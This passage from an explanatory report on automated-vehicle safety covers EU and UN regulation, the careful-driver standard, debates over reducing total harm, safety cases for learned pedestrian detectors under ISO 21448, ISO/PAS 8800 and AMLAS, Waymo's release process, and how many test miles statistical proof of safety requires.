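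ISO 21448 lets the company choose the principle, the unit and the population, so a company that wanted a particular answer could probably find a combination to support it. Betschinske and colleagues note, however, that the company must take the relevant legislation into account.

### How EU law defines unreasonable risk

For fully automated vehicles, EU Regulation 2022/1426 defines unreasonable risk more specifically than ISO does. It defines it as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, that is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle "in comparable transport services and situations" within the ODD. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026, changing three other definitions but not this one.

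The manufacturer still sets the acceptance criteria. It must consider any available accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles", and the state of the art. A footnote gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that it also leads to an absence of unreasonable risk.

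The invented shuttle would just meet the indicative figure. At 30 km/h, it would cover 300 million km in 10 million hours, which is close to the British average of one death per 309 million km for all road traffic (converted from the miles that Koopman and Widen cite). At a steady 100 km/h on a motorway, the same figure would allow only one death per billion km. A limit per hour is therefore much stricter per kilometre for fast vehicles than for slow ones.

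*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that the regulation uses the notion of unreasonable risk consistently, but criticizes it for leaving manufacturers unable to tell how to deal with anything beyond net accident statistics. The definition also leaves open whether the comparison vehicle is a new car with modern safety equipment or an average car on the road, which could make a large difference.

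Some protection for individuals comes from the regulation's performance requirements, which apply whatever the average:

- At up to 60 km/h in towns and on rural roads, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h.
- If the pedestrian was hidden from view, the vehicle must cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.
- The system may not treat the lives of people outside the vehicle as less important than those of its passengers.
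- If harm to someone is unavoidable, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics.

The 2026 amendment goes further for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. At speeds of up to 30 km/h, the system must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path in the direction of driving. This requirement would be unrealistic on a motorway, but a car moving slowly through a garage can nearly always stop.

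The type-approval authority assesses the manufacturer's safety argument through targeted spot checks and tests. If the authority is satisfied, the regulation treats the residual risk as acceptable for putting the vehicle type into service. The manufacturer is still responsible for safety over the system's lifetime, so it cannot cite the approval to excuse a later defect.

### The UN rules and the careful driver

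On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two closely related texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. They cover systems from level 3 upward. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law-firm publication, a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. A GTR is a template that countries including the United States, China and Canada may turn into national law.

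UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, while Britain's Department for Transport (2026), in *Automated Vehicles*, expected early 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation No. 185, because the underlying treaty gives countries six months to object.

Both texts require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They don't attach a number to this. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the GTR as a framework built on the safety case, with no single "bright-line" measure of performance. Manufacturers have duties at several stages:

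- They must run a safety management system, meaning the company's own rules and responsibilities for safety, from development through to operation. Auditors examine it.
- They must test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that their test environments, simulators included, are credible.
- They must submit a safety case, which sets out claims about the system's safety, the arguments for them and the supporting evidence. An approval authority reviews it under the UN Regulation. Under the GTR, the reviewer may be another assessor, depending on the country.
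- After deployment they must monitor how the vehicles perform and report significant safety events to the authorities. The vehicles must record safety-relevant data.

The "careful" driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose impaired drivers do 5% of the driving and cause 30% of the deaths. The remaining drivers then cause 70% of the deaths in 95% of the driving, so their death rate is about 74% of the average. A system 10% safer than the average driver would be about 22% more dangerous than the unimpaired drivers. It would have a positive risk balance but fall short of the UN standard.

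How manufacturers should make the comparison is still under discussion. The draft guidance describes the careful driver as a "general concept" and a "technology-neutral comparator", according to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum. Under the draft, each manufacturer explains how it determines and applies the concept, and may combine several approaches. The draft does not presume that any approach is better than the others. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 for possible adoption.

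The draft gives examples of two kinds of approach. One uses a reference driver, such as a computer model with a fixed reaction time and braking force. The manufacturer places the model in the same traffic conflict as its own system and compares the outcomes. The result depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres in a second, so a reference driver who reacts half a second later needs nearly 7 metres more to stop.

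The other kind is based on behaviour. The Department for Transport reports that British officials have adapted the framework used by driving examiners to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a test for lane-keeping systems that defines a careful driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Behaviour is easier to picture than a death rate, and participants in the department's public workshops also tended to describe careful driving in those terms. But an examiner sees only a small sample of driving, and may miss a rare, fatal weakness in a system that drives well for hours.

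Britain has adopted the careful-driver standard in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and is now consulting on how to apply it. The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results, collision rates vary between types of road, and collision data arrive only after the authorities have had to decide. It also decided against requiring more than the careful driver's level of safety. Some respondents had called that level unambitious, but the department expects a higher one to delay deployment and its safety benefits.

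These are good reasons for not relying on a number at the time of approval. But without one, two manufacturers can claim to match the careful driver and mean quite different things, so the authority needs officials who can tell a demanding driver model from a lenient one.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a vehicle before release. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that countries in the GTR agreement are expected to start a process for adopting some or all of an agreed text. A country that finds it can't do so gives notice of the reason. NHTSA is also collecting comments until July 2027 for an update of its guidance on automated driving, which will be voluntary, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which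 tracks vehicle rules. For now, the manufacturer largely decides whether the risk is reasonable, and the federal regulator may disagree later.

### Is it enough to reduce total harm?

The EU definition and a positive risk balance both compare overall risk. The case for judging a system this way is strong. If human drivers in a country kill 3,000 people a year, and automated cars would kill 2,700 while doing the same driving, then keeping the automated cars off the road means 300 more deaths a year. A death is an equal loss whether it is caused by a drunk driver or by a car that misclassifies a bicycle. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, say that a 2017 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Groves popularised the idea that a 10% improvement on human drivers should be enough for deployment.

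Some would go further and accept more deaths in the short term if this brought much safer cars sooner. Koopman and Widen object that people on the road today would bear the risk for a benefit that may never materialize.

The public may want a much larger improvement than 10%. Koopman and Widen cite Liu and colleagues, who found that people might tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. This is some of the more direct evidence on what "societal moral concepts" might mean in practice, but it should carry limited weight because people who ask for a hundredfold improvement also ride with human drivers every day.

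Koopman and Widen accept that automated vehicles should have a positive risk balance, but argue that this is not sufficient, partly because the comparison with human drivers can be misleading. A new automated car on empty city streets in good weather will look safe compared with the average human driver, whose car may be 12 years old and who also drives on dark rural roads in snow. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous types of road as on the safest.

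They also describe a "risk subsidy". A company might fit its automated cars with emergency braking, which many older cars lack, and find that they have 10% fewer deaths than the national fleet. The braking could account for the whole improvement while the automated driving made the cars more dangerous. They cite an analysis by Goodall, which estimated that early adopters' crash rate, after adjustments, was 11% higher when a partial automation feature was on. A defender of averages can accept all of this and ask for a comparison with similar cars on similar roads.

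The objection about *risk transfer* would remain even with better data. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but the pedestrians didn't choose to ride in it and may get little benefit from it. A 2020 European Commission ethics report recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk, even if total risk falls.

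A strict version of this rule could block almost any improvement. With enough categories, such as cyclists over 60 or pedestrians at night, some group will nearly always do worse, if only by chance. Koopman and Widen concede that limits on risk transfer may reduce the total safety benefit. The British draft principles take a middle position and rule out any "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group. That seems sensible, although the department has not said what would count as disproportionate. The street cleaners in the shuttle example would be a good test, because their risk is above the MEM limit but may be lower than it was with human-driven minibuses on the same streets.

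Koopman and Widen's next objection concerns *negligence*. Suppose a driverless car runs a red light and kills someone on a crossing. A human driver who did this could face prosecution, and a good driving record would not excuse them. They write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want the law to hold the automated system to the same standard of care as a human driver, and to make the manufacturer responsible when the system breaches it.

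This argument is convincing about liability but less so about permission to operate. A court can convict a bus driver without closing the bus company, and it could likewise make a manufacturer pay for a crash while its generally safer cars stay on the road. But one driver's lapse is little evidence about the company's other drivers, whereas every car in a fleet may run the same software. If one car runs a red light because of how the light looked, the others may do the same in similar conditions.

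A company also should not exclude crashes from its safety record just because someone else was legally to blame. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet of robotaxis that other cars hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. The driver behind is legally at fault every time, even if the robotaxis keep braking for no visible reason. Koopman and Widen therefore want automated cars to do better than human drivers both in the crashes they cause and in crashes overall.

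Their remaining objection is about *recurring, avoidable defects*. They imagine a system that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, but in which every remaining death happens because the car rolled through a stop sign. Most people would expect the company to fix this, however good the total. NHTSA, the US regulator, already works this way. It usually responds to a specific dangerous behaviour with a recall, and rarely judges a vehicle by its overall crash rate. Tesla, for example, had to recall cars that rolled through stop signs.

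Taking the whole fleet off the road could lead to more deaths if its passengers went back to more dangerous human drivers. This is a good argument against a long ban, but a weak one against requiring a repair or restricting the cars until the repair is ready. Koopman and Widen ask for risk reduction "on a behaviour-by-behaviour basis", which amounts to adding ALARP to the positive risk balance. A good average is a weak defence for a company that can prevent a known kind of death at reasonable cost.

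Clause 7 of ISO 21448 goes beyond a single average by also ruling out known scenarios that put specific road users at unreasonable risk. Industry practice goes beyond a single average too. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, sorts its acceptance criteria along several dimensions, including how severe the harm could be, what role the car plays in a conflict with other road users, and whether a criterion applies to single events or to totals.

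A system can pass some criteria and fail others. One that halved deaths overall but slightly raised the risk to cyclists would be acceptable under the EU definition of unreasonable risk but not under the 2020 ethics report. Under the British draft, the answer would depend on the meaning of "disproportionate".

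## What evidence would show that no unreasonable risk remains?

Once a company has chosen an acceptance criterion, it has to convince others that its car meets the criterion. Engineers do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument that clause 12 of ISO 21448 requires before release is a safety case for SOTIF. Britain has required safety cases from operators of offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, a rule introduced after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

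### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a *claim*, a statement that can be true or false, such as "the shuttle brakes in time for pedestrians". Smaller claims that are easier to check support it, and these are supported by *evidence*, such as test reports, design analyses and records from the road. The *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claims. The *assumptions* are statements the argument relies on without proof, for example that the shuttle never leaves its district.

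Engineers call a doubt that could overturn a safety case a *defeater*. Suppose a test report shows that a shuttle's detector found 9,990 of 10,000 pedestrians. A critic might produce a video of the shuttle driving at a child, which would contradict the safety claim. She might discover that some test images were also in the training set, which would inflate the score. Or she might accept the score but point out that the company took all the images in summer, while the shuttle also runs in winter. In a good safety case, the company lists the defeaters it could think of and answers each one with more evidence, a changed design or a narrower claim.

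The people who write a safety case usually want the product to pass. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The list of defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) is the main protection against this bias, and it works best when someone outside the project writes part of it.

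### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

For the 200 hypothetical shuttles from the four verdicts above, the company claims that the pedestrian detector does not cause unreasonable risk. Nobody can test that claim as it stands, so the company first has to turn it into something it can measure.

The EU's indicative criterion is one death per 10 million hours. If the company allocates a tenth of this to pedestrians whom the shuttle misses, meaning that it fails to detect them in time to prevent a collision by braking, the limit for these deaths is one per 100 million hours. If a shuttle has to brake for a pedestrian once every ten hours, there will be 10 million such encounters in that time. If one in ten missed pedestrians dies, the shuttles can miss at most ten people in those encounters, or one in a million.

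| Part of the case | Content for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Claim | The pedestrian detector does not cause unreasonable risk |
| Context | One city district, up to 50 km/h, no snow |
| Argument | The risk is acceptable if the shuttle misses at most one pedestrian in a million encounters, and tests and analysis show that it does |
| Evidence | Test drives, simulations, analysis of known misses, tests of a lidar that backs up the camera |
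| Assumptions | One encounter every ten hours; one death per ten misses; the lidar usually works when the camera fails |
| Defeaters | The tests left out difficult conditions; rain disables both sensors; an update changed the detector |

Most of the numbers in the argument describe the district and the rest of the shuttle, so the team that trains the detector could not get them from its images. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the company assumed, the permitted miss rate halves, even though the detector has not changed.

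### Six things the case needs

The company can't count misses until it has specified safe behaviour. A shuttle that travels at 50 km/h, takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop, so the detector has to report a pedestrian before the shuttle gets that close. The company also has to specify who counts as a pedestrian, including people in wheelchairs or pushing bicycles.

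Even a perfect detector can't make up for a gap in this specification. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, describe an automated car passing parked vehicles too fast to stop for a pedestrian who is about to step out between two of them. In their analysis, the developers forgot to specify that hidden areas may contain people. Fixing this means first correcting the specification, then labelling hidden areas as well as visible pedestrians in the training images.

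The case also needs *coverage of the relevant triggering conditions*. A million encounters in dry daylight would be weak evidence about a wet evening. Ten conditions, such as lighting, rain and clothing, with five values each, give almost 10 million combinations, so the company can't test them all. It has to explain why the ones it tested represent the rest, and estimate how much it has not yet discovered.

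The company then needs *a bound on the rate of hazardous behaviour, with a stated confidence*. "At most one miss in a million encounters, with 95% confidence" means that if the true rate were higher, results this good would occur less than 5% of the time. The shuttles would have only 100,000 encounters in the million hours they drive each year, so collecting this evidence on the road would take many years.

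When testing reveals a miss, the company needs *an explanation of the error that is good enough to show that a fix removes the whole class of errors*. Suppose the detector misses several people with umbrellas. The engineers add 5,000 umbrella images to the training set, and the detector now finds those people. This may have solved the problem if umbrellas were the cause, but if the detector relies on seeing a head, it will still miss someone when a box on their shoulder hides their head. An explanation is stronger evidence if the engineers use it to predict new errors, find them in a test, and show that the fix removes those too.

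The shuttle's lidar can help only with enough *independence between parts that back each other up*. If the camera misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the lidar one in 100, multiplying the rates gives one in a million, which just meets the target. The multiplication is valid only if the lidar is no more likely to fail when the camera has failed. If heavy rain affects both, and the lidar misses one in ten of the people the camera misses, the combined rate is one in 100,000, ten times the target. Testing the two sensors separately would not reveal how often they fail together.

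Finally, the case must *stay valid after updates and as the world changes*. Retraining can change millions of parameters at once, so evidence about last month's detector does not automatically apply to this month's. The district also changes, for example when a hire company puts 500 electric scooters on the pavements. The shuttle company should state in advance which tests it will repeat after an update and which events would make it withdraw the shuttles.

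ISO 21448 doesn't set out these six needs as a list, but the clause titles that ISO gives in the standard's table of contents show where each belongs:

| What the case needs | Clauses of ISO 21448 |
|---|---|
| 1. Specification of safe behaviour | 5 (specification and design), 6 (hazards and acceptance criteria) |
| 2. Coverage of triggering conditions | 7 (search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions), 10 (known scenarios), 11 (unknown scenarios) |
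| 3. Bound on the rate of hazardous behaviour | 6.5 (acceptance criteria), 9 (test strategy and validation targets), 10.7 and 11.3 (residual risk) |
| 4. Explanation of errors | 7.3 (analysis of insufficiencies), 8 (modifications), then 10 again for the changed system |
| 5. Independence | 5.3 (architecture), 7.3 (analysis of insufficiencies), 10.6 (tests of the integrated system) |
| 6. Validity over time | 8.4 (updating the specification), 13 (operation) |

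Clause 12 brings the results together. Explanation and independence are the hardest to match to the standard, because neither has its own clause. A company could complete the whole process and record for each error only that it retrained the network and the error went away.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

ISO 21448 covers machine learning in part of an annex. In December 2024 ISO published a much longer treatment, the 172-page ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. This publicly available specification adapts both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI elements in vehicles. It also applies to some systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

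ISO/PAS 8800 provides principles for a "project-specific assurance argument", ISO's term for a safety case, rather than a list of tests that would make a neural network safe enough. ISO writes in the published introduction that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or product characteristics needed for an acceptably low residual risk. Its reasons are that AI has too wide a range of applications and that the state of the art is changing too quickly. According to the scope, ISO describes properties that a company can use to construct a "convincing safety assurance claim", but does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. A company therefore can't prove that its detector is safe just by showing that it followed ISO/PAS 8800.

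The specification extends the causal model of ISO 21448 into the learned component. It classifies errors by their root causes and their effect on safety. For the shuttle, a root cause might be a training set with very few wheelchair users. The network then gives wheelchair users low scores, which is an output insufficiency, and the shuttle does not brake. Engineers use the causal model to derive safety requirements for the component and measures to reduce the risk.

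Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, show what such requirements look like. The authors work at the chipmaker Qualcomm. Their example is a level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned component has to determine whether the car is on a suitable road. If it mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, the car may offer hands-off driving where it can't steer safely. Their requirements include the following:

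- At least 99% of the component's decisions must be correct, with no more than one false decision in ten hours of driving.
- Accuracy must fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by up to 5 metres, the camera image is moderately noisy, or there is light to moderate rain or fog.
- Accuracy may differ by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas.
- If the component's confidence score falls below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and start a controlled slowdown within 100 milliseconds.

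This is far more specific than "the component shall be safe", and engineers can test every item. But the example also sets a target for the whole function of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false decision in ten hours is one per 1,000 km. To meet the target, the rest of the car and the driver would have to prevent 999 out of 1,000 false decisions from causing an undesired event. Abbaspour and colleagues propose measuring the resulting risk in validation and tightening the requirements if it is too high, for example by raising the confidence threshold to 0.85. Raising the threshold would help only if the component's false decisions tend to have low confidence.

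The step from a target for the vehicle to a target for the network is the weakest part of ISO/PAS 8800. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification assumes someone has already broken down the vehicle's acceptance criterion into error rates for the AI component, which has not been done for level 3 systems. Nolte and colleagues similarly point out that ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability between the two levels but gives no specific method. The shuttle calculation above is a simple version of such a breakdown, and three of its inputs were guesses.

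*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates battery charge, explains that developers may need to adjust the safety requirements if the AI system can't meet them. If the shuttle's detector can't detect objects far enough ahead for 50 km/h, requiring less range is reasonable as long as the company also lowers the speed. Changing only the range requirement would increase the risk.

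ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset almost as a product, with requirements, a design, an implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. The company also analyses the dataset for gaps that could affect safety. Abbaspour and colleagues stress that each safety requirement should link to the corresponding dataset requirements in both directions. If the shuttle must detect wheelchair users, an auditor should be able to check how many the training set contains, and an engineer who deletes images should be able to see which requirement they served. After release, the company monitors the component and must reapprove any modified version before it goes into service.

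The argument has its own clause, with sections on the categories of evidence and on the role of quantitative targets beside qualitative arguments. Later clauses supply evidence about the requirements, design, data, tests, safety analysis and operation. The argument needs both quantitative and qualitative support. A miss rate can be measured, but someone has to judge whether the test images represent the shuttle's district and defend that judgement. An annex gives an example of a full argument. In the August 2024 draft, ISO added "assurance claim points" to the example, which are places to justify confidence in a particular assumption, inference or piece of evidence. A critic would do well to start with these points.

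*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) drafts part of a safety argument for large language models in vehicles, with delayed steering as the hazardous event. It finds that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for such models.

Nolte and colleagues caution against blaming all of this on AI. They say research and standards separate "AI" and "non-AI" problems too strictly, when much of the difficulty comes from the open world the car drives in. They are right about much of the list above. A planner with hand-written rules would also need a specification that mentions hidden pedestrians, coverage of rare conditions, and monitoring after release. The big difference is that an engineer can often trace a hand-written planner's wrong decision to a particular rule, whereas Nolte and colleagues describe a large network as effectively a black box.

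### AMLAS and UL 4600

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is guidance from the University of York for building a safety case for a single learned component. It covers each stage from the component's safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, and lists the documents developers need to produce.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies all of AMLAS to a system much like the shuttle's. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that uses a learned detector to avoid hitting pedestrians on rural roads. Its developers published the software and a complete safety case for the detector, including all 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes. This shows that a small team can complete an AMLAS safety case and make it public. The safety case is weak evidence about real roads, because SMIRK runs only in a simulator and its developers warn against ever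 using it in a real vehicle.

According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), AMLAS focuses mainly on assurance during development, so it offers less help with updates and changes in the world.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, covers the whole vehicle throughout its life, including maintenance and recharging. It requires a safety case but does not prescribe a technology or set a numerical pass mark for risk. A company could use UL 4600 for the shuttle, ISO/PAS 8800 for its perception system and AMLAS for the detector. Under all three, the company would have to show that its evidence is sufficient.

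### The argument that a company can do this now

Waymo has to decide this in practice because it puts cars on the road without a driver. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to build the case for deployment, and offers its own process as a "concrete, proven model".

In 2023, Waymo described its method for building a safety case. For each acceptance criterion, Waymo has to support two claims: that the criterion is reasonable, and that credible evidence shows the system meets it. It judges the evidence by how rigorously it was produced and how much of the problem it covers. The case is a set of tables with a column for limitations and another for counter-arguments, where Waymo has to name alternatives and explain why it rejected them, in direct response to the worry about confirmation bias.

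Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, add the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a release is ready. They do not organise them by the six needs, but most of the criteria fit:

| What the case needs | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| 1. Specification of safe behaviour | Requirements with measurable checks; compliance with road rules; collision avoidance compared with a reference driver |
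| 2. Coverage of triggering conditions | Hazard analysis, including functional insufficiencies; coverage of scenarios with high injury potential, and how often new ones turn up |
| 3. Bound on the rate of hazardous behaviour | Predicted collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers; rates of improper stops and slowing |
| 4. Explanation of errors | Root causes of bugs, which Waymo rates by the worst plausible harm |
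| 5. Independence | No separate criterion; the hazard analysis covers the system's architecture |
| 6. Validity over time | Comparison with earlier releases; monitoring in the field |

Three criteria are missing from the table. The first covers cybersecurity, which is outside SOTIF. The second covers only pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, so a good record with other cars can't hide a poor one with them. The third, risk management, tracks gaps in the requirements. A risk that is still above "very low" after engineers try to reduce it becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline, and someone has to review and approve it.

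One criterion uses collision avoidance tests, in which Waymo compares its system with a reference driver of the kind in the UN draft guidance. Here the reference is a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. Another road user starts each conflict, for example by pulling out in front of the car. Waymo checks whether the system does better than the model, equally well or worse, both in whether it crashes and in how badly people would be hurt. It then adds up the results for each group of scenarios, and each group has its own minimum score.

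Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation starts, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results. The owner of each method writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. Separate safety experts write the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

The board can approve a release with restrictions. It can exclude conditions such as denser fog, introduce the software gradually, limit the fleet's total mileage, and allow more miles in one city than in another. Suppose the company expects one serious crash per 10 million miles, but the true rate for a new release is ten times as high. If the first stage is limited to 100,000 miles, the expected number of serious crashes is only 0.1. The limit keeps the expected harm from a wrong prediction low, but it does little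 to reveal the mistake, since there is about a 90% chance that the stage would pass without a serious crash.

This is a strong case that a company can assemble adequate evidence today. It doesn't depend on understanding every layer of a neural network, because most of the criteria concern what the whole car does. One method can catch what another misses, and Waymo can now check its predictions against its crash record. We license human drivers after a short test, without being able to inspect their brains, so someone who insists on a full explanation of the network before release would have to say why this combination of evidence is worse.

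However, the twelve methods are not fully independent. Several rely partly on simulation, so an unrealistic simulator could bias their results in the same direction.

### What outsiders cannot check

Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets and quantitative benchmarks. They want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after a more precise discussion of which metrics to use. Other Waymo publications explain how the company sets some of its targets. Still, a release must meet its target for predicted collisions, and an outsider can't tell from the criteria whether that target is demanding or lenient.

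The safety case is not public either. The 2023 paper presented methods without results, and the evidence column in Waymo's template links to internal documents. Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked a whole deployment or restricted an active one, but they do not describe these events. Descriptions of them would be some of the most informative evidence, because they would show which risks the company considers unreasonable.

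Even with all the documents, an outsider could not recalculate the final decision. The board combines the results qualitatively, and no criterion automatically overrides the others, so two careful boards could disagree about the same twelve reports. Favarò and colleagues explain that nobody can currently add up all the risks of such a complex system into one number. They also state that the criteria are not intended to be sufficient on their own and depend on processes and tools that the paper does not cover.

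Waymo's evidence may still be strong. A company has legitimate reasons to keep some of it from competitors, and an authority can inspect confidential documents, as the new UN rules envisage. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro et al., 2025) offers guidance for judging how well the evidence supports each claim, but an outside assessor could use it only with access to the evidence. In the United States, where no federal authority approves vehicles before release, the public mostly has to trust the company's own reviewers until crash data are available. Waymo could let the public check more of its case without revealing how its software works, for example by publishing its targets, how many releases its board has rejected, and how often it still discovers new scenarios that could seriously injure someone.

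## How far must a car drive without harm to prove the point?

One item in a safety case is how often the car does something hazardous. A company can measure this by driving its cars and counting the hazardous events. Annex C of ISO 21448 contains a formula for how far the cars have to drive. The distance is a few million kilometres for false emergency braking, but hundreds of millions for deaths.

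### The formula in Annex C

Hazardous events are rare and come at irregular intervals, so ISO models their number with a *Poisson distribution*. This gives the probability of any number of independent events from their average rate alone. If a car causes *A* events per kilometre on average, it should cause λ = *A*τ events in a test of τ kilometres. The probability of exactly *k* events is

*P*(*k*) = exp(−λ) × λᵏ / *k*!

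where exp(−λ) means 2.718… raised to the power −λ. The probability of no events at all is exp(−*A*τ).

Now let *A* be the highest acceptable rate. A car whose true rate is slightly above *A* is too dangerous, but it might still finish the test without an event, by luck. The company decides how large a chance of this it will tolerate, calls that chance α, and makes the test long enough that exp(−*A*τ) falls to α. Solving for the distance gives

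τ = −ln(α) / *A*

where ln is the natural logarithm. With α = 0.05, −ln(α) is almost exactly 3, so the car has to drive three times the average distance that the criterion allows between events. Engineers usually state the confidence, 1 − α, which is 95% here.

In the earlier braking example, statistics on driving distance and rear-end collisions gave a limit of one false braking per 3 million km. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit, it must drive 9 million km without braking falsely. ISO recommends using the highest plausible figure for the distance driven and the lowest for the number of collisions, which makes the limit stricter. A safety factor of 2 would double the test to 18 million km.

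ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard's example uses 67%, which would shorten the braking test to 3.3 million km. But at that level, a system just over the limit would pass one time in three.

Carmakers can cover such distances. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) describes a learned emergency-braking system that ran in "shadow mode" for its first 10 million km. The software recorded when it would have braked, without braking, and experts reviewed every such decision. That distance would be enough for the 9 million km test if the experts found no false activations. The developers used the reviews to calculate the ratio of justified to false activations, which does not show how many kilometres lie between false ones.

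Shadow mode suits emergency braking because each activation is a short, separate decision. It is less suitable for an ADS that does all the driving, because a human driver controls the car's position and speed, so the system never encounters the results of its own decisions.

### The same sum for deaths

In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. By the formula with α = 0.05, an automated car would have to drive 3.0 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, made this calculation famous. In its example, 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

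A bigger fleet would finish sooner. Kalra (2016) estimated in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would need six weeks. But a company with 10,000 cars on public roads has more or less released the product already, and if the cars were only as safe as human drivers, crashes during the test would kill about three people.

The American death rate has since risen and fallen again, so the required distance has changed too. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles for 2021, which corresponds to 217 million miles, and an estimated 1.10 for 2025, or 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the newest figure, 1.02 for the first half of 2026, or 294 million miles. The full-year figure for 2025 is the better benchmark because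 the rate tends to be higher in the second half of the year.

Where the cars drive makes a larger difference. NHTSA estimated 0.49 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts and 1.60 in Mississippi for the first quarter of 2026. A company would need 611 million miles without a death to show that its cars match drivers in Massachusetts, but only 187 million to show the same for Mississippi. A single quarter is a noisy sample, but the example shows how much a company could reduce the required distance by choosing a dangerous place for comparison.

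A test that allows no deaths is also hard on good cars. The company can instead allow one death and drive further. The formula then has to include the probability of one event as well as none:

exp(−*A*τ) × (1 + *A*τ) = α

For α = 0.05 the solution is *A*τ = 4.74, which gives about 435 million miles. The extra distance makes a safe car more likely to pass:

| True death rate of the car | Chance of no deaths in 275 million miles | Chance of at most one death in 435 million miles |
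|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 5% | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 22% | 31% |
| A tenth of the human rate | 74% | 92% |

A car twice as safe as human drivers would therefore fail either test more often than not. The company also has to choose between the tests before it starts. Suppose it plans for 275 million miles, records a death before reaching them, and then decides to continue to 435 million. A car no safer than human drivers now has two opportunities to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. The ordinary method does not allow a test to be extended this way, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, so the company has to start again.

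Passing either test would only be evidence that the car is no worse than human drivers, since a worse car could pass by luck. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to show that it is better. If the cars are 20% safer, the fleet needs about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating this with 95% confidence. If they are 5% safer, it needs 215 billion miles. Even measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles if that rate is close to the human one, because that precision requires about 96 deaths.

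Less severe events happen more often, so they are easier to count. Kalra and Paddock used rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. At those rates, showing a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes. A large fleet could drive these distances, but people don't report every crash, which complicates the comparison. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before release, and that also holds for deaths at today's rates.

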